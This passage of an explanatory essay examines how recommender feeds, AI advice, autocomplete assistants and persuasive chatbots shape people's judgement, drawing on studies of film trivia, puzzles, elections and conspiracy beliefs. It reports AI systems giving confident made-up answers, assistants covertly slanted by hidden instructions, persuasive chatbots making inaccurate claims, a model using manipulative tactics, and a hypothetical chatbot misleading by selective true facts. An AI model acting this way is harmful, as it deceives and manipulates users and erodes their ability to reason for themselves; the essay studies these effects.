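The feed may have replaced some users' judgement even if the average effect doesn't show it. Suppose a user came to regard the Trump investigations as illegitimate because her feed had stopped showing her any reporting on the evidence. However well she reasoned, her conclusion would depend on what the feed selected. The drop in news posts makes this a realistic worry, although she could still read the news elsewhere.

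Researchers could test whether the algorithmic feed replaces people's judgement by giving people on both feeds the same strong evidence about the investigations, some of it favourable to Trump and some not. If people on the algorithmic feed revised their opinions as readily as the others, the feed would have influenced them without making them unresponsive to reasons. If they ignored evidence that would once have persuaded them, the feed would have come much closer to replacing their judgement. The existing experiment measured where people's opinions ended up, which isn't enough to tell influence from replacement.

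### Can people opt out?

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on *profiling*. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and, where they offer several options, to let users switch easily.

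These rules would let Marta leave a feed that predicts her reactions. But a platform could comply by showing everyone the same popular posts, so she would still be subject to the operator's criteria. A chronological feed gives the operator less discretion, but it favours people who post constantly, and in the Meta experiment it showed users more material from untrustworthy sources.

Many people will never opt out of the ranked feed. Three-quarters of the participants were already using X's default feed when the 2023 experiment began, much as many employees keep the retirement contribution rate their employer picked. If people do opt out, their choice may not last. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen another one.

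The most serious problem for an opt-out seems to be that the feed's effects persist. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, Marta would still follow the activists she found through the algorithm after opting out, and would probably keep the opinions she formed by reading them. But this doesn't make the opt-out pointless. People who cancel a newspaper also remember what it persuaded them of, and Marta's new opinions don't need undoing if she has good reasons for them.

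Turning off the algorithm can still change what a user reads. In the 2023 experiment, people who turned it off saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news organisations. Seven weeks may have been too short for this to affect their opinions. The right to opt out would probably do more good if platforms asked people to choose a feed when they joined, before recommendations had shaped whom they followed. Platforms could also show existing users which accounts they had found through recommendations, so they could decide whether to keep following them.

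Regulators can examine information that individual users can't. The European Commission is investigating X's recommender systems and has ordered the company to keep records about its algorithms until the end of 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days*. Internal records might show why X changed a weight or retrained a model, which the published code can't show.

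Musk also said in 2025 that users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. Marta might ask for local news, the best arguments on both sides of the pool vote, and fewer posts written to make her angry. She would then be setting some of the criteria herself, as with a choice engine she controls, and the feed would be closer to something she consults deliberately.

How much control Marta gained would depend on how the system used her request. If it only adjusted the scores slightly and the weight on replies stayed high, the angry post about pensioners could still come first. Grok would also have to judge what counts as a good argument on each side, and a change to its instructions could bias that judgement for every user at once. Marta would be safer if she could compare the result with a feed built by someone else. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, already lets users switch among feeds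 that other people have built without giving up the accounts they follow.

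## AI answers shown unasked and AI answers requested

X's feed shows Marta posts she never asked for, while an assistant usually waits for a question. Under the ideal of deliberate consultation, this protects her because a person who decides to ask stays in charge of what happens next. But the same answer can reach her whether or not she requests it. She requests an AI answer when she types a question about the pool into a chatbot, but if she types it into a search engine, an AI summary may appear above the links whether she wanted one or not.

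Giving people wrong answers helps show whether they treat unrequested and requested AI answers differently. When people follow correct advice, it is hard to tell whether they relied on it or would have reached the same answer on their own.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments (1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4) with 3,132 people. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely write about such details online, so language models tend to make up answers. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted writing "I don't know", leaving a blank or typing nonsense as suspending judgement, and measured how often participants did so.

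The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun. In Study 1a, participants could send it each question live. In the later studies, they saw one of three saved answers it had given earlier to each question. Two of the eighteen saved answers match the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied the AI every time would have got about 11% right.

In Study 1a, people without AI suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, Study 1b, the figures were 44% and 3%. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this rule at every question and could request advice. Study 4 was the same, except that the advice appeared automatically.

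This table shows how the average participant's answers differed without AI (first figure) and with it (second figure).

| | Suspended judgement | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, advice on request, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 41% → 88% |
| Study 3, advice on request, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| Study 4, automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
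| Study 4, automatic advice, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

The share of right answers fell, so some people must have given up an answer they would have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. With no money at stake, people scored no better than if they had copied every AI answer.

People were also much more confident with AI. In Study 2, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

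Putting ten cents at stake on each question made a modest difference. In Study 3, people with money at stake requested AI advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without. They also suspended judgement somewhat more often and got more answers right. Money didn't improve accuracy for people without AI, presumably because they were already using whatever they remembered. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. Still, the payment rule implies that the average person in Study 3 lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it, though anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question.

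### Did it matter whether people asked?

Having to request the advice seems to have protected people very little. With no money at stake, the AI reduced suspension of judgement by 30 percentage points when people had to request advice and by 33 when it appeared automatically. With money at stake, the reductions were 33 and 32 points, respectively.

The simplest explanation is that people nearly always asked for advice. Participants in Study 3 requested it on 88% of the questions when they had nothing to lose, so they saw almost as many AI answers as the people in Study 4 who had no choice.

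The researchers tested requested and automatic advice in two separate studies rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other, which weakens this comparison. Both studies recruited Americans through the same website and used the same questions and stock answers, so the comparison is still informative. But the margin of error on the three-point difference is about eight points either way, so the researchers could easily have missed a small protective effect.

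The studies also tested a very limited kind of request. Participants pressed a button that submitted the question as written. They couldn't reword it, ask the AI how it knew, or tell it to say if it wasn't sure. Marta can do all of these with a chatbot, and consulting one deliberately includes deciding what to ask as well as when. So the studies show that being able to decline advice isn't much of a safeguard, but they didn't test careful questioning.

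### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

The advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' study was usually wrong, but this doesn't show, as they argue it does, that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what people have reason to think about it, and these participants didn't know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so someone used to assistants like these had decent grounds for believing the advice.

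The fall in suspension of judgement is therefore ambiguous. If Marta looks up the capital of Mongolia, she stops saying "I don't know", and nobody thinks she has lost anything. Some participants may likewise have thought they had learned the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people suspend judgement just as rarely when the AI is usually right. If they do, the fall would often be harmless, for the same reasons that it is rational to defer to a more reliable adviser.

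The result is more worrying for questions that nobody can answer. The hardest film question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. ChatGPT answered that she drives a scooter and Gemini that she takes the bus, and neither response indicated that the model lacked the answer. Suppose Marta asks how many children in her town can't swim, and nobody has ever counted. A council official would probably tell her that, and she would know to leave the number out of her reasoning. If a model gives her a plausible figure instead, she loses her reason to suspend judgement when she should.

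Researchers call the better alternative *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of it as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly counts four outcomes, since a person can follow or override advice that is right or wrong. The film studies show little about how well people can tell right advice from wrong, because nearly all the advice was wrong and people had only their memories to check it against. A better test would mix right and wrong advice on problems that people can work out for themselves.

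### Puzzles that people could check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran such a test with 1,372 people and seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, suppose a swimming cap and goggles cost $11 together, and the goggles cost $10 more than the cap. Most people first think the cap costs $1, but then the goggles would cost $11 and the total would be $12. The correct prices are 50 cents for the cap and $10.50 for the goggles.

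Participants with AI could chat with GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the AI's available answers were wrong.

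Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as people do with a calculator. The following rates cover only the puzzles where people opened the chat.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
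| First experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 92% | 58% |

The gap between the two columns roughly measures how well people told good advice from bad. It is small in every row except the last.

*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted wrong answers "80% of the time", but this well-known figure covers only the puzzles on which they opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 53% of the puzzles where it would have misled them, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles. Even 42% overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong answer was the tempting one and some people would have given it anyway.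 The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better guide to the harm.

Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that a participant didn't think, because they may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave classify every case of following a wrong answer as surrender.

### Reasonable reliance and failure to check

These participants did better with AI than without it. If half the AI's answers were right, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. Suppose the AI is right on a share *q* of the puzzles and people go on using it in the same way. They break even when

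71*q* + 32(1 − *q*) = 46

which gives a *q* of about 36%. Access to any assistant more accurate than that would have raised their scores. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and on these figures it paid off even with an assistant that was wrong half the time.

But people could have done much better by checking the AI's answers. It takes a few seconds to add $1 and $11 and see that they don't make $11. Someone who checked every answer this way would have kept nearly all the benefit of the correct ones and avoided many of the mistakes. So even when it is reasonable to consult an assistant, it can be a failure to accept its answer without checking.

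That failure is more serious when the answer is easy to check and a mistake would do more harm. The film participants couldn't easily check whether a cartoon turtle was green, and little depended on it. Marta can check a claim about her father's tax against his last bill, and he would bear the consequences of a mistake, so the assistant's good record is a weak reason for her not to look.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests people can do this when they have a reason to. Some participants earned twenty cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out straight away whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. This suggests they became better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it.

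Participants in this experiment always got money and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them caused the effect. The distinction matters because feedback would have shown participants that the assistant was often wrong, and Marta seldom gets feedback like that. Even with immediate feedback and a reward, participants who opened the chat still followed most of the wrong advice.

Some people resisted wrong advice much more than others. Across the three experiments, people were less likely to follow it if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking, and more likely to follow it if they trusted AI more. They answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just used the AI. In the second and third experiments, people who opened the chat no more than once did about as well as people with no AI, whether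 the AI's answers were right or wrong.

### Suggestions that appear as people type

Trivia and puzzles have right answers, but Marta's vote depends partly on what she values. The best evidence about opinions comes from writing assistants, which suggest ways to finish a person's sentences without being asked.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept by pressing tab. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

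People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and an unfavourable assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted people's answers in a survey afterwards. Among people who had written alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant.

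Laziness explains some of the effect on participants' writing, because people who finished quickly were more affected. But people who spent four to six minutes on the task also wrote more in line with the assistant, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 30% of those whose views it contradicted disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those whose views it supported.

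Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask people for their opinions beforehand, so they could only compare groups. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, filled this gap with two experiments involving 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, with or without an AI assistant that favoured the tests. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions.

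People who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing changed their opinions less than people who saw the suggestions while writing. Unless they just skimmed the list, this suggests that at least part of the effect may come from the process of writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one possible explanation, that writers with an AI assistant spend less time searching their memories for ideas and more time evaluating and developing the assistant's. Marta might plan to write to the newspaper about her father's pension but end up improving the assistant's sentence about children's safety. Williams-Ceci also suggests that people may infer what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it.

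The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone didn't change. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started and told others straight afterwards. Neither made any difference, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

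Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave participants a medical task with AI recommendations, some of them wrong. Participants followed fewer of the wrong recommendations when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong than when they presented the same information as how often it was right. The warning may have worked because a medical error is something specific to look for. A one-sided suggestion about the death penalty may contain no error, so it is less clear what a warned person should do about it.

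These effects look large compared with those of X's feed, which took seven weeks to shift some political opinions by about five percentage points. But the writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task, and nobody knows how long the change lasts. The assistants were also deliberately extreme. In a sample that Jakesch and colleagues had people rate, 86% of the full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Naaman argues in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that a biased model could swing an election by moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That is possible, but people who change a survey answer about fracking may not change their vote, and the shift might fade before polling day.

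As with Grok, a hidden instruction of a sentence or two was enough to slant the assistant's output, and most people thought the result was fair. They could see every suggestion, but the slant only becomes obvious when many suggestions are taken together. This is influence, and probably manipulation on several philosophical accounts. It didn't completely replace people's judgement, because most people's final opinions still depended heavily on their earlier ones.

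### What a request can protect

When AI answers appear only on request, people can choose not to see them. How much this protects their judgement depends on how often they choose not to ask. The film participants asked about nearly everything, so having the choice hardly helped them. The puzzle participants left the chat closed about half the time, and those who rarely opened it continued to reason at their own level and make their own mistakes. But people who asked for an answer usually accepted it, so requested advice can replace a person's judgement as thoroughly as advice shown unasked.

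Unrequested advice takes this chance away, and ignoring the advice may not restore it. People who never press the tab key to accept a suggestion have still read it, and in Dolan's account of the experiments, their opinions moved too. If Marta wants to know what she thinks about the pool before an assistant influences her, she has to turn off its suggestions before she starts to write. It can also be unclear whether a suggestion was requested. She may have switched the suggestions on a year ago to help with work emails and not thought about them since.

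It may matter more whether people form their own view before they see the AI's. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. That is far below the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. People may trust their judgement of faces more than their arithmetic, and the 80% includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

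Naaman has a similar habit. He told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. Some designers want assistants to encourage this by asking questions first. Before asking about the pool, Marta could write down that she is inclined to vote no because of her father's tax. If the assistant then recommended a yes, she could see what it had left out.

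The habit has a drawback on factual questions, because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it when a more reliable adviser disagrees. The drawback is smaller when Marta is deciding how much her father's pension should count.

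## Chatbots instructed to persuade

The writing assistants added an opinion to a task that people had begun for another reason. A chatbot can also argue for a conclusion in a conversation that someone chooses to start. Suppose the campaign for the new swimming pool puts a chatbot on its website, and Marta opens it because she has questions. She decides when to start, what to ask and when to leave, which is most of what deliberate consultation requires. But the campaign has already decided what the chatbot should persuade her to believe.

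CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI that texts voters, sometimes to persuade them. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were also asking general assistants for election information before the November midterms, and that some chatbots recommended candidates.

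### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

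They then measured what increased this effect. The starting points in the table come from Hackenburg and colleagues' later version of the paper.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
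| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The method in the second row is a kind of *post-training*, which means adapting a model after its main training. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train one model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method improved leading commercial models much less, but their developers' ordinary updates also affected persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, although the two were probably the same size.

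Personalisation had much less effect than people who worry about hypernudging might expect, never more than one point with any method the researchers used. The models received only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, so a year of Marta's private conversations might be more useful to a persuader. Still, the researchers compared personalised and generic AI persuasion directly, and the dispute over nudging had lacked such a comparison.

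Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less persuasive than facts.

The claims became less accurate as the chatbots became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but only 62% were when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

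The false claims were probably a by-product. A model that has to keep producing supporting facts may run out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

### Voters in three countries

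A related group tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

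| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These gaps compare people who talked to rival chatbots, so a single chatbot moved the average person about half as much. People who initially favoured the opposing candidate moved further. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Donald Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

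The American effect was probably smaller because voters had already heard so much about both candidates. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the gap was about 23 points among people without strong views. That group had only 193 people, so the figure is rough, but Marta's vote on a pool loan is more like this case than like a presidential election.

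The effects faded. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the American effect lasted for more than a month, but they inferred this from how closely each person's later opinion followed the immediate change. When they compared the two groups directly, the remaining gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

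The researchers instructed the chatbots to keep their claims factual, except for those they told to avoid facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate still made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, find this uncomfortable because it means AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even if the operator asks for honesty.

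### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same technique can make beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence point by point. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the experiments involved 2,190 believers, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

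Costello and colleagues found that belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and that the effect was still there two months later. The effect also held for people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, have since extended the result to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

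*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI* tested the same chatbot on 955 people, describing it to some as an AI and to others as a human expert. The chatbot worked equally well under both descriptions. This suggests that people didn't change their minds only because they deferred to AI as an impartial authority, with little regard for its evidence. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that their chatbots worked in spite of being seen as AI.

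These tests make it unlikely that people were persuaded because they defer to AI in particular. They are weaker evidence against deference in general, since people may also defer to a human expert. A better test would keep the chatbot equally confident but vary the quality of its evidence. If people were weighing the evidence, good evidence should persuade them much more than bad evidence.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

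*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test, and its result is discouraging. The study compared AI with several groups of people at political persuasion, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did.

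Most of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They didn't improve significantly. The AI normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

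Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When more of their partner's claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that it had made things up, and they felt they learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So the conspiracy believers probably ended up with more accurate beliefs because the researchers chose an accurate conclusion and the model had plenty of true evidence for it. The believers' own ability to detect bad evidence may have contributed little. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

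Most of the effect on political opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion can also change what people do. In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' (2026) *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, talking with AI for about seven minutes increased the share of people who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments.

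Getting people to sign a petition may interfere less with their judgement than changing their opinions. The AI systems that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and presenting facts was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Someone who has long opposed nuclear weapons, and signs a petition because a chatbot helped them plan when to do it, is still acting on their own view.

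### Testing for manipulation

None of these experiments separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

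Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive them or invent facts. A third group turned over information cards instead of having a conversation. The cards also favoured one side, so comparing this group with the others shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information. Participants could then act on their opinions, in one case by committing money.

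The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed by topic and country, so a model that seems harmless when discussing policy in Britain may be harmful when discussing money in India. The model didn't consistently influence people more when it used these tactics more often.

That last result suggests that a chatbot trained never to invoke guilt or false urgency might still move people towards its operator's goal, so removing such tactics may not be enough to make chatbots safe. However, the experiment measured any change in belief or behaviour, including change that came from good arguments, so it can't show how much of the influence was harmful.

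### Adapting to the listener

A poster about the pool shows everybody the same argument. A chatbot can find out that Marta is worried about her father, drop the argument about property values and try another, then a third if that fails. It never gets tired or annoyed, and it can adapt its arguments like this for everyone in town at once. This is the main reason to expect conversational AI to be more powerful than older forms of propaganda, and Vargiu and Nai think it could make chatbots much more influential than conventional campaign media.

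The evidence that chatbots persuade by adapting to the listener is mixed. In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But a nine-minute conversation can include many more facts, so the gain may not have come from adapting to the listener. The slowed-down AI lost its advantage over people even though it could still adapt to every reply. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the petition experiments, a chatbot that could switch between strategies did best, but only by a few points.

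A more basic objection from sceptics is that most people won't talk to a political chatbot at all. The experiments paid people to take part. Most participants in the British study stayed beyond the two exchanges required for their fee, but they had signed up for a survey and had nothing else competing for their attention. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* reports that the difficulty of getting many people to engage with political chatbots substantially limits their real-world impact. Vargiu and Nai add that voters meet many conflicting messages and can ignore any source they like.

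Even with a captive audience, a chatbot may be no more persuasive than an advertisement. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues and found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more. Science in Poland's article says the American chatbots had about four times the effect of advertising, but that figure comes from comparing the chatbot experiment with measurements from earlier elections. The direct comparison is better evidence, at least for policy issues.

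Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by about two percentage points. If a campaign's chatbot did as well but only 20,000 people used it, it would change 400 votes. An advertisement that changed the vote of only one viewer in 200 but reached 600,000 people would change 3,000.

This is a good reply to fears about campaign chatbots, but a weaker one when the operator runs an assistant that people already use. If 300,000 of those voters asked their usual assistant about the election, and it was as persuasive as the experimental chatbot, it would change 6,000 votes without the operator having to recruit anyone to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility in the debating study. Even if both sides in a contest have equally good AI, the companies that supply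 it could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

The figure of 6,000 is probably too high. A quick question about a candidate isn't a nine-minute argument, a stated intention isn't a vote, and users might notice an assistant that kept arguing for one side, as they noticed Grok's changed instructions. Suspicion does reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive after people had read a warning that it was politically biased. (It was arguing for views that most academic economists share, so the warning also protected some misconceptions.)

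None of these studies offered a persuasive chatbot to randomly chosen voters, let them ignore it, and then measured how they voted. A campaign that already texts voters with AI could run that experiment by not texting a randomly chosen group. Until then, the laboratory results are best read as estimates of a chatbot's effect on people who stay in the conversation.

### When every statement is true

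Suppose Marta does stay. She asks the campaign's chatbot what the pool would cost her father, and it replies ninety dollars a year, less than two dollars a week. When she says he lives on a small pension, it tells her that pensioners can postpone the tax until they sell their homes. She asks why the town can't keep the old pool, and learns that it leaks thousands of gallons a day and was closed for eleven weeks last year. She asks whether enough children would use a new one, and the chatbot answers that 140 are on the waiting list for swimming lessons. Marta checks all of this, finds it true, and votes yes.

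The chatbot didn't mention that Marta's father would pay $2,250 over twenty-five years. It also left out that postponed tax collects interest, that the council could patch the old pool for a tenth of the price of a new one, and that the waiting list is long mainly because the town can't find enough swimming instructors. A chatbot instructed to argue for the other side could have answered the same four questions with these equally true facts, and Marta might well have voted no.

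She used her judgement throughout, unlike the film participants, who copied answers they couldn't assess. She asked sensible questions, checked the answers, and would have changed her mind if the tax had turned out to be nine hundred dollars. But her vote still depended on which chatbot she happened to open.

This effect can be strong. Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether the new pool is a good idea, five on each side, and each multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten stays at 50%. Someone who hears only favourable facts rises to 77% after three and 88% after all five.

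The mistake is to treat the chatbot's facts as a fair sample. If Marta knew that the chatbot would always find five points in the pool's favour, hearing five should hardly change her mind. She is much like the users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, who don't allow for what the platform knows. Telling people about the chatbot's aim may not correct this. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still did. But if the facts were new to them, they may have been right to change their views a little.

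Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem either. In the American experiment, a chatbot told a voter worried about Social Security and Medicare that Trump had promised to protect them. Lin and colleagues had another AI model rate such statements, and it gave this one 75 out of 100. Its explanation was that the promise was real but the chatbot had left out Trump's earlier openness to cuts. The checker caught this omission, but catching everything missing from a whole conversation would be much harder. A chatbot could score 100 on every statement and still leave someone with a lopsided view. Rand, quoted by The Good Men Project, says accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

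Having to tell the truth does limit what an operator can do with a chatbot. If the pool were a terrible idea, the chatbot would have trouble finding a true and reassuring answer to each of Marta's questions, and she might become suspicious when it changed the subject. But most political questions that reach a ballot have respectable arguments on both sides, so a chatbot can usually argue for either one without saying anything false.

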